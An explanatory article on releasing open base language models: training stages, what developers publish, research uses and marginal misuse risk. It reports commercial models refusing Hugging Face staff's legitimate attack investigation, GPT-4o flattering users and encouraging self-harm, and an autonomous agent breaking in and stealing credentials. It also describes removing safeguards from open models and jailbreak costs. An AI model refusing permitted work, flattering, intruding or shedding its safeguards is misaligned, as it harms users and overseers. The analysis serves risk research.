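# Release norms and governance for openly available base language models

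## What a base model is and what is published with it

A base language model is a neural network that a developer has trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or refuse requests. Few people use one directly. The chatbots they know run on aligned models, which are base models trained further to behave as assistants. When a developer publishes a base model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, study it or train it for other purposes.

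Developers of base models choose what to upload and under which licence. The sites that store model files and the cloud companies that list models apply their own rules, and governments regulate parts of the process. No single body decides which models become public or on what terms. How much each can control depends on what a base model is and what the developer releases.

### From raw text to an assistant

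Every large language model begins with pretraining. The developer gathers a very large body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to give the actual next tokens a higher probability. Training maximises the sum, over all positions t in the text, of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the token that comes next. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts, programming languages and much else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes runs of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and calls the result a "base model".

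Predicting web pages well is a different objective from helping a user. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues made that point in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, the OpenAI model from which the standard recipe for alignment derives. They started with GPT-3, a base model, and had 40 contractors write demonstrations of good answers. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, using about 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations. Next, the contractors ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a person would prefer. The last step was reinforcement learning. The language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and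 the training algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the researchers put worked examples into GPT-3's prompt, so careful prompting left most of the gap. But the training made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the last step of training made these losses much smaller but did not remove them all.

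Developers have since added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from such later training and from extra computation when the model is used. A base model published today may therefore lack much of the developer's work on reasoning, as well as the assistant's behaviour.

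### How a base model behaves

The InstructGPT paper includes the illustrative prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". An aligned model responds with five ideas. A base model continues the line as if it opened a document. For example, it might produce "List three things you enjoyed about your first job. Bring both lists to our next session", as in a career coach's worksheet, one of many documents that could open that way. A user who wants the five ideas does better to type the beginning of a text that contains them, such as a magazine headline followed by the number 1. GPT-3's early customers seem to have worked this way. They seldom sent instruction-like prompts to the ordinary GPT-3 models, so Ouyang and colleagues had to ask their contractors to write the first ones.

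A base model has no trained refusals either. If the prompt is the opening of a harmful document, nothing in the training objective makes the model stop, and its continuation depends on what the training text contained. It may still occasionally produce a refusal, for instance if that text included chatbot transcripts in which an assistant declines a request.

A base model is still not a neutral record of human writing. Developers choose sources, delete duplicates and filter out some harmful material before training starts, and the remaining text contains errors. inclusionAI, the name under which the Chinese company Ant Group publishes its models, warns in its notes on an earlier base model, Ling-2.6-flash-base, that the training mixture included web and synthetic data and that the model may reproduce factual mistakes from it. Many developers also end with mid-training, a shorter stage in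 which text prediction continues on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. If that dataset contains text laid out as instructions and answers, the resulting base model will answer instructions more readily because it has learned to predict such text, though how much more readily depends on the mixture. Two models labelled "base" can therefore behave quite differently, since the label indicates which training steps a model has not been through.

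Alignment changes the weights that pretraining produced. An aligned model is a file of numbers with the same layout as its base model, and it has no separate safety component that a user could remove. The filters that a company places around a commercial chatbot, however, are separate software, and the company does not release them when it publishes only the weights.

### What a developer can publish

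A training run leaves behind much more than one finished model, and a developer can publish any part of it.

| Part of a release | What it is | What it lets a user do |
|---|---|---|
| Final base weights | The network before any alignment | Run it as a text predictor, fine-tune it, or continue pretraining on a new language or field |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training | Restart from an earlier point, or study how abilities develop |
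| Aligned weights | The network after instruction and preference training | Use it as an assistant without further training |
| Training data | The text, or the tools to rebuild the collection | Trace outputs to their sources; look for bias, copyrighted works or leaked test questions |
| Code | Programs for running the model and for training it | Run the weights; with the training code, repeat or alter the process |
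| Logs | Measurements recorded during training | See where the run became unstable, and compare another run with it |

AI2, an American research institute, has published nearly all of this for its OLMo models. *OLMo* (2024) lists more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, one for every 1,000 training steps, along with the logs, the full pretraining text and tools that show which text the model saw at each step. *Olmo 3* (2025) extends the release to every stage, checkpoint and piece of data in the model's development, which AI2 calls the "model flow". Researchers can use this material to trace a passage of the model's reasoning back to the training text behind it, which they could not do with the weights alone.

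Most developers publish far less. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes ordinary open-weight models as "only the *final* artifacts" of a long process, and too little to support many kinds of research. Developers also withhold the base weights of some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B.

A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, but that does not make it open source. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often call such models open source although the developer has withheld the data and the training pipeline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not count Meta's Llama models as open source, because Meta published the weights and the code for running them but withheld the training code and attached a licence with restrictions. Formal definitions of open source differ over how much a developer must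 release. The missing parts may not matter to a company that only wants to run a model, but they do matter if it has to account for the model's origins. The newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out that without the data, the company cannot identify the training sources, check them for bias or judge its exposure to copyright claims.

Openness in this sense is separate from alignment. A developer can publish aligned weights and keep the base model private, or offer a base model only through an API, an interface that lets users send prompts to the developer's machines.

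### The Ling-3.0 base models

Ant Group's release of 20 August 2026 shows how finely a developer can divide the base stage. The company had published the aligned Ling-3.0-flash and Ling-3.0-tiny earlier that month. According to *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西), a developer then asked for the base version of tiny on Hugging Face, a site that stores model files. The developer argued that a small model suited researchers with little money, who had more use for one they could still shape. Nine days after publishing the aligned tiny, Ant put base versions of both models on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, a similar Chinese site.

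Tiny has 7.9 billion weights, of which 1.3 billion are active for any one token, and flash has 124 billion, of which 5.1 billion are active. Ant published three checkpoints of each.

The pretrained checkpoint is taken at the end of large-scale pretraining, before mid-training, and suits users who want to design their own mid-training with other data. The mid-trained checkpoint has completed Ant's mid-training, and comparing it with the pretrained one shows what the curated data changed. The merged checkpoint is the final base model and the natural starting point for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Both models share one training recipe, so a laboratory can try a method on tiny with less compute and move to flash once it works.

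The merging step needs some explanation, because it affects how well a base model takes further training. During training the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end, which improves the finished model but makes the run awkward to extend: anyone who wants to add data must go back to a copy from before the decline and plan a new one. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, a paper from Ant's Ling team, keep the rate constant after a short warm-up and average several saved checkpoints instead. Suppose the team saves four in a row, θ₀ to θ₃, and the updates between them are g₁, g₂ and g₃. Their plain average is

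θ₀ − ¾g₁ − ½g₂ − ¼g₃

and the later an update came, the less it counts, much as if the learning rate had been falling all along. Other averaging weights imitate other shapes of decline. The equivalence is approximate, since it treats the updates as independent of one another.

To test the method, Tian and colleagues took a model with 16.3 billion weights that had already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens, and trained it on 400 billion more in two ways. The best merged checkpoint averaged 63.95 across their benchmarks, against 62.67 for the best checkpoint trained with a falling learning rate. The gain is small, and the developer measured it on its own model. The flexibility probably matters more to outside users, who can resume from the mid-trained checkpoint at a constant learning rate, save copies as they go and merge them. They cannot redo Ant's own merge with different averaging weights,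 because that requires the whole series of saved copies and Ant published only one mid-trained checkpoint per model.

Ant advises against offering the base models to the public as chatbots without further training, and against using them in safety-critical settings without additional alignment and evaluation, but nothing in the weights enforces this advice.

### What changes once weights are public

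*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-weight models are hard to manage because people can modify the weights arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. These properties also let outsiders study and adapt a model without asking permission.

Modification means that a user can change any number in the file. With an aligned model, the obvious abuse is to train the refusals away, and users have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident. Casper and colleagues hold that a user can undo any model's safeguards given enough data and training, so protective techniques can at best make this laborious. A base model has no trained refusals to remove, so users modify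 it to add what it lacks, such as an assistant's manner, a neglected language or a skill the developer did not want it to have.

Hardware limits this. At two bytes per weight, Ling-3.0-flash-base needs about 248 gigabytes of storage and tiny about 16. Having few active weights reduces computation, but the machine must still store every weight. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk of misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

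A company that serves a model through its own API can oversee its use by identifying customers, looking for signs of abuse and closing accounts. When people run the weights on their own machines, the developer cannot see how they use the model and usually cannot trace a harmful output to whoever produced it. Users can also switch off any filter the developer ships with the weights. API providers have only a limited view of what customers do with a model's output, but they do see the prompts. The publisher of an open-weight model sees download counts, which do not show who is running a copy or for what purpose.

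Two OpenAI releases compared by Casper and colleagues clearly show the difference in reversibility. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A hosting site can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a real barrier for casual users, but a determined user can find a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can also publish a repaired checkpoint but cannot make anyone install it, and models already built on the faulty one keep the fault. Copies also cross borders, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight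 models as a shared international concern for that reason.

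## What people do with base models that aligned models do less well

People download base weights for a few narrow purposes: to generate more varied text, teach a model a new language or field, study how training works, or test an alignment method. An aligned open-weight model would work just as well for some of these.

### Varied output

Preference training pushes a model towards the answer raters like best. This suits questions with one right answer, but some tasks need a spread of answers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) measured how much of that spread alignment removes. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 and 70 billion weights, with four aligned models built on it. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct, and the other three follow Tulu 3, a published alignment recipe. Tulu-SFT uses only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model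 learns to imitate example answers. Tulu-DPO adds direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and Tulu-Full then adds reinforcement learning.

The simplest task was to produce a random whole number from 0 to 10. The researchers collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time, and the other aligned models also gave it far too often, as people do when asked for a random number. The base model's most common answer was also 7, but its answers were much closer to uniform. On a chi-squared measure, the aligned models' answers were roughly ten times further from uniform, or worse. Alignment therefore seems to have amplified a bias from pretraining. Adjusting the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities, did not remove the bias, and the 70-billion-parameter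 models did worse than the 8-billion-parameter ones.

Results were more mixed for sequences of ten numbers. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu models chose numbers more evenly overall than the base model, but they did so by avoiding repeats. Ten independent random draws from eleven numbers most often contain three repeats. The base model's sequences also most often contained three, while the aligned models' sequences most often contained none.

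Any programming language can generate random numbers, so this test is mainly diagnostic. Games are closer to a practical use, because a predictable player will lose. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that used the model's probabilities to counter its most likely move. In hide and seek, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

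| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

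The base model's play was the closest to random every time, though still far from it. In rock paper scissors, it typically gave its most likely move a probability of about one half, compared with one third for a random player. The larger Llama-Instruct gave one move a probability of nearly one in some rounds, and all the aligned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

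For the last task, the 70-billion-parameter versions of the base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full wrote four-line poems. Paid annotators made 720 comparisons between pairs of poems, judging originality, pleasantness or overall preference, and the researchers used the results to pick a winner on each criterion for four subjects. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects and the preferred poem on one, but never the most pleasant. Its winning poem about coffee dealt with adenosine and synapses, while the aligned models wrote about aroma and morning.

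The ratings also suggest an explanation. Annotators' preferences correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Many alignment methods train on such preferences, so they may teach models to write pleasantly at the expense of surprise. This evidence is limited, however, because it comes from only four contests and all the models descend from one base. A user who wants more variety might also try a lightly aligned model first, since Tulu-SFT came second in three of the four game columns.

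West and Potts favour giving the general public only safe systems, and say that their findings about lost abilities are no argument for a general release of large, untested base models. They add that less skill at unpredictable play may even be good for safety, because people use such strategies in competitive and sometimes deceptive settings.

### New languages and specialist fields

A team that wants a model to work well in Latvian or in patent law can continue pretraining, which means training the model further on next-word prediction with a large body of text in that language or field. A base model suits this because it was already trained on the same objective. The same training tends to shift an aligned model back towards predicting documents and weaken its assistant behaviour, so the team would have to align it again. If the team has only a few thousand questions and answers to train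 on, an aligned open model is usually the easier starting point.

The need comes from the mix of training data. Prelude 9B, a base model from the European research consortium OpenEuroLLM, covers 35 languages, but English, mathematics and code make up 80% of its roughly ten trillion training tokens, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). The other languages therefore share about two trillion. Some developers build models specifically for neglected languages. The model card *TildeOpen 30b* describes a base model with 30 billion weights, funded by the European Commission and meant for Nordic and Eastern European languages with little support elsewhere. It covers 34 languages, including Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia.

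A team that adapts someone else's base model usually inherits its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the tokenizer's vocabulary has few word fragments from a language, each word in that language takes more tokens, so a page takes more computation to process and uses up more of the text the model can read at once. OpenEuroLLM tested two of its own vocabularies on 200 Wikipedia articles in each of 38 languages. The larger, with 262,144 entries, needed an average of 2.12 tokens per word, about 8% fewer than the 2.31 needed by the smaller. These figures don't measure how well a model understands the text.

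Researchers who want to isolate the effect of the training language need models that differ in little else. OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025) provides such models. They share an architecture and tokenizer, and each was trained on 100 billion tokens of a single language. The release includes a checkpoint for every 1,000 training steps. A team can use one of the models as a baseline for its own multilingual model.

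None of these figures measures how much continued pretraining improves a model in a new language. To measure that, a team has to test the model before and after training, in its old languages as well as the new one, because new training can erase earlier learning. The damage may depend on which checkpoint the team starts from. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) examined this question in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, though for fine-tuning, a smaller intervention than continued pretraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints of AI2's OLMo-1B on a set of dialogues with human preferences. A checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but worse afterwards, by up to 3% on a test of instruction following and about 2% on several standard benchmarks. After fine-tuning, it performed about as well as a checkpoint trained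 on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues suggest that weights become more fragile as pretraining goes on, so a change of the same size does more damage. The public OLMo checkpoints could not settle this, because each was saved at a different point as the learning rate fell. The researchers therefore trained very small models, of 15 to 90 million weights, from scratch, lowering each one's learning rate to zero. They then fine-tuned the models on subjects such as mathematics and code. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, models that had pretrained longer lost more of their ability to predict ordinary web text. But 7-billion-weight OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens did not show the reversal, in which further pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse. It may appear in them with more pretraining, or not at all. Only a team with intermediate checkpoints can test for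 it.

### How abilities arise during training

Researchers who want to know when a model gained an ability need copies saved during training, because an aligned model, or even a final base model, shows only the end result. Few developers publish these copies. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), a study of how models compress their training data, describes the shortage as a major obstacle to research on pretraining.

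OpenEuroLLM, a consortium, released Prelude 9B on 2 December 2026, with its weights, checkpoints, code, configuration, logs and evaluations under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. During training, OpenEuroLLM reported that it saved a checkpoint every 2,400 steps and that each step processed 2,048 passages of 4,096 tokens, so the checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart. Each checkpoint comes with its continuations of four stock sentences in 36 languages, as a quick check that it produces coherent text. OpenEuroLLM intended the checkpoints for studying training and warned against using them in products.

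If the finished model garbles names in short Norwegian texts, a researcher can run the same texts through earlier checkpoints, find the first one that makes the mistake, and check the logs for what was happening at that point. As GeekRadar notes, establishing the cause still takes a controlled experiment. OpenEuroLLM had also not yet published the data for the last two trillion tokens of training, when the learning rate fell. Outsiders can compare the model before and after that phase but cannot repeat it.

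AI2's models have supported more of this research so far, including a result that bears directly on alignment. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, asked when a model first represents traits such as malice or flattery. Inside a language model, each token is a long list of numbers, its activation, which changes from layer to layer. Earlier work had found that a trait corresponds to a direction among these numbers, called a persona vector. Base models do not reliably follow an instruction to play a character, so the researchers gave 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B a description of someone called Alex, malicious in one version and harmless in the other, and let the model continue the story. A second model discarded continuations that were incoherent or did not show the trait. The persona vector v is the difference between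 the average activations in the two sets:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

The researchers then added the vector to the activations h at one layer while the model was writing,

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

where μ is the typical size of an activation in that model and c sets the strength of the push. If the text becomes more malicious, the vector has captured something the model uses.

Trait vectors taken after only 0.22% of pretraining worked, and vectors from very early checkpoints still shifted the behaviour of the fully aligned model. The effect of the malice vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector still barely worked at the end of pretraining. The early directions were rough versions of the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would mean identical. Among the stages of alignment, supervised fine-tuning weakened only rudeness, and direct preference optimisation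 did most to weaken malice and flattery.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that alignment adjusts characters that pretraining has already formed. The transfer from early checkpoints supports this conclusion, as does a similar result on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. But intervening on a model shows what it can be made to write rather than what it writes unprompted, and the study covers four traits in two fairly small models. The method also needs a checkpoint that can already write coherent text, so the traits may form earlier than it can detect.

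Researchers in other fields also use these checkpoints. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compared ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, taken between 1 billion and about 4 trillion training tokens, with recordings of brain activity. It linked a difference between the brain's two hemispheres to the point at which the model acquires grammar. Ai2 reports that another team tested several Olmo checkpoints on mathematics and found that skills tend to appear in roughly the order schools teach them, with arithmetic before algebra, even though the training data was in jumbled order.

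For some research questions, access to the training data matters more than access to the checkpoints. Two researchers at Georgia Tech needed more than Olmo 3's weights, base or aligned, to study which kinds of writing had given the model its social reasoning, the ability to interpret people's feelings and intentions. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how they sampled 5.68 million of the training collection's 1.26 billion documents and estimated each sampled document's influence on the model's test answers. Stories, customer support exchanges and other writing about people had the most influence. When the researchers made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, its social reasoning fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category.

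### A starting point for alignment research

A researcher who wants to measure the effect of an alignment method needs a model that has not already been through another one. For example, aligned models have often already had some reinforcement learning on mathematics, which makes further gains hard to attribute.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains models with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. If a model still gets better at mathematics, the improvement must draw on something it had already learned. The paper applies the same training to 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, 25 from the main stage of pretraining and 12 from mid-training, to compare how the model responds at each stage. With only the final base model, researchers could not separate the effects of the two stages. That model would also be a poor baseline if its mid-training included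 worked answers.

Developers of alignment methods also need to return to the base model repeatedly. Marin, an open development project, pretrained a base model called Snowball with 67 billion weights, about 2 billion of them active for any one token. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports more than 100 differently aligned versions, each with a record of its data, code and parent model. The released version descends from a family of 14 models that the team linked by fine-tuning, two kinds of further optimisation and merging. Most checkpoints got worse on at least some benchmarks, so the team needed earlier copies to return to. Researchers at Berkeley and the Jülich Supercomputing Center also contributed, one of them by training the model to correct its own mistakes.

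Sometimes it is useful to compare two stages of alignment that come after the base model. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, found that preference training had made Olmo generally more capable but also more likely to comply with harmful requests, for instance when the user framed them as fiction. According to Ai2, Goodfire traced part of the problem to training pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. Goodfire could find these pairs because the individual examples are public.

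### Investigating an attack

The best-documented defensive use of open weights in 2026 did not involve a base model. In July an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems through a malicious dataset and collected credentials. To reconstruct the attack, the company's staff wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried commercial models, but the safety guardrails blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the company later identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

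The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face said that analysis with AI took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model in-house kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

The investigators' use of GLM-5.2 shows the value of open weights with fewer refusals, not of base models as such. They needed a model that would follow instructions over a long log, which a base model does poorly without further training. An earlier Fortune (2026) article calls GLM-5.2 Z.ai's flagship and cites reports that it matched Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Running it in-house avoided any provider's filters, but an open-weight model can still refuse requests, depending on its alignment.

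Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an incident. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

### How many people need one

West and Potts note that the vast majority of users interact only with aligned models, but a count of direct users understates the value of publishing base models because it misses people who use something built on them. Portugal's Amalia, a publicly funded model meant partly to reduce dependence on American suppliers, illustrates this, although it may not be a bare base model. *Portugal debuts first open-source AI model as Europe pushes for tech sovereignty*, in The News, calls it a "foundation model", which does not settle the question. Its backers did not launch it as a public chatbot but expect institutions to build on it, and the first projects include a museum guide,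 a lesson-planning assistant for teachers and decision support for the navy. A museum might download the weights once and serve thousands of visitors, so download counts would be a poor measure of a base model's reach, even before allowing for copies that people pass on or never use.

The doubt applies more to some releases than to others. Most of the training research above used models with fewer than ten billion weights, and it depended on frequent checkpoints and public data. Researchers could not have traced when a trait forms using only the final base weights of a much larger model. Ai2's five Olmicro models are smaller still, with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, and they share one training recipe so that researchers can compare sizes under matched conditions. A team adapting a model to a language or a field has more to gain from a large base model than these researchers do, because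 the team wants a capable product.

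## How much risk a published base model adds

A base model will continue a harmful document that an aligned model would refuse to write. Whether publishing the base model makes harm more likely depends on what a person with bad intentions could already use, including an aligned open-weight model with its refusals removed. A release's marginal risk is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models, tools and information allow.

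### Marginal risk as a method

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) turns this idea into a six-step method based on threat modelling in computer security. The method can be applied, for example, to scam emails aimed at a company's employees.

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone fraudster and a state agency work differently.
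2. Establish the existing risk. Fraudsters sent such emails long before they had language models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and fraud laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences. Filters can catch a scam whether a person or a model wrote it, so better prose may help the fraudster less than one would expect.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new. Models might also help them build better filters.
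6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how quickly models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

The method yields different results for different threats. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, a misuse of image generators rather than language models. Users could adapt an open image model to depict a specific person, people without expertise could then run it on a laptop, and such images had already harmed people.

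Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete, including ones on biological weapons, disinformation and phishing. An incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show on its own that open models have raised the risk. The team thinks the debate has been so contentious partly because researchers had been analysing different steps under different assumptions.

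The method is not meant as a rule for deciding on a release. It does not weigh the benefits of publishing against the risk, and it cannot cover threats nobody has thought of. Its results also go out of date. The judgement on software vulnerabilities depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on better models not upsetting the balance between attack and defence. In April 2026 Anthropic said its closed Claude Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a republished Financial Times investigation. An open model with similar skill would need a new assessment.

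### When an aligned version is already public

Kapoor and colleagues compare open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. For a base model, the useful comparison is often just with the aligned version that the developer has already published, as Ant had with Ling-3.0.

Suppose someone wants to cause a particular harm. Let a be the cost of making the aligned open model comply, b the cost of making the base model useful for the same harm, and c the cost of the cheapest other route, such as a different open model, a closed model with weak safeguards, or a search engine and patience. Each cost includes money, time and the effort of learning what to do. Before the developer publishes the base model, the misuser pays the smaller of a and c. Afterwards the misuser pays the smallest of all three, so publication lowers the cost by

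min(a, c) − min(a, b, c)

The numbers in this table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Illustration | a | b | c | Cheapest route before | Cheapest route after | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is cheap to remove | 50 | 200 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Alignment is cheap to remove, and the base model is cheaper still | 50 | 10 | 80 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Alignment is durable and other routes are expensive | 5,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 |
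| Alignment is durable but another route is cheap | 5,000 | 200 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Publishing a base model adds risk only if the base model is easier to misuse than both the aligned model and every other alternative. Even then, it can save a misuser no more than the effort of misusing the aligned model, which includes removing its alignment. While alignment is easy to remove, publishing the base model therefore adds little risk, however easy the base model is to misuse. If developers learn to make alignment durable, the aligned model will become harder to misuse, and the base model could become the easiest option. More durable alignment would thus strengthen the case for withholding base weights, unless another easy option remains or the developer has made the base model harder to misuse too by building in safeguards during pretraining.

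The order of publication affects how much risk a release appears to add. Suppose misuse costs 50 with the aligned model (a), 200 with the base model (b) and 80 with neither (c). Publishing the aligned model lowers the misuser's cost from 80 to 50, and publishing the base model afterwards lowers it no further. A developer who assesses only the base model will find no added risk, although the two releases together have lowered the cost by 30. A developer planning to publish both would do better to assess them together, since the pair lowers the cost by c − min(a, b, c). Publishing only the base model lowers it by c − min(b, c).

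A lower cost also does not necessarily mean more harm. A drop from 4,000 to 200 matters if some people would spend 200 but not 4,000, and the number of such people depends on the harm. Costs also differ between people, since a base model may be easier for an experienced programmer to use than for a beginner. The comparison assumes that every route leads to the same result, but an aligned model with further training in reasoning may handle a long technical task that its base model cannot. In that case, b has to include the cost of giving the base model that training.

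### What the routes cost at present

The available evidence suggests that a is low. The Irish Times reports that the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. Many users would not have to do even that, because other people have shared their altered models. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face has over 6,000 models with one common type of alteration, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* later gave a figure of more than 8,000. For someone who downloads one of these, a is little more than the cost of running any open model. The counts do not show how many of the models work well or what people do with them, and the Financial Times' test did not establish that the altered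 model's answers were accurate enough to be useful.

Misusers seem to gain more from removing safeguards when the model is larger. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The gap widened with size in both families tested, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, but compliance reached up to 95% once the safeguards were removed. Removal hardly changed the models' scores on a test of related biological knowledge, which ranged from about 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion.

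The refusals had evidently hidden knowledge without erasing it, and the base models presumably contain most of it too. But Dombrowski and colleagues measure the safety gap by proxy, multiplying a model's compliance rate by its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions, which may overstate how well it would answer a dangerous one. Their models also had no safeguards designed to resist tampering, so the results do not show how large the gap would be with such safeguards.

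In *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that base models could give harmful answers about as risky as those of aligned models fine-tuned for malicious purposes. They tested models of the Llama 2 generation and used GPT-4 to score the answers for qualities such as clarity and detail. A high score from a language model does not show that anyone could have acted on the answer, but the result does weaken the assumption that a base model is safe because it follows instructions poorly.

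Withholding the base weights may not stop the public from getting a similar model. OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b in aligned form in August 2025. Within two weeks, the researcher Jack Morris had released a version that behaved much like a base model and answered requests the original would refuse (VentureBeat, 2025). Morris did not claim to have recovered OpenAI's original base weights, and his version kept traces of the assistant's behavior. Outsiders can't measure how closely it matches the original base model because they don't have access to that model.

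The cost of other routes varies more. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get four leading closed models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of two models failed for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A misuser can choose the weakest suitable model, so c depends on the least careful provider. The price of breaking the safeguards may understate c for a closed model, because the provider might notice the attempt and close the account.

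These findings are rough, and none measures a, b and c for the same harm. But they suggest that today's open models resemble the cases in which alignment is easy to remove, where publishing the base model adds little risk.

### Evidence from a biology laboratory

A compliant model is dangerous only if it helps someone do something they could not otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Comparing the groups directly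 tested what language models add to existing information.

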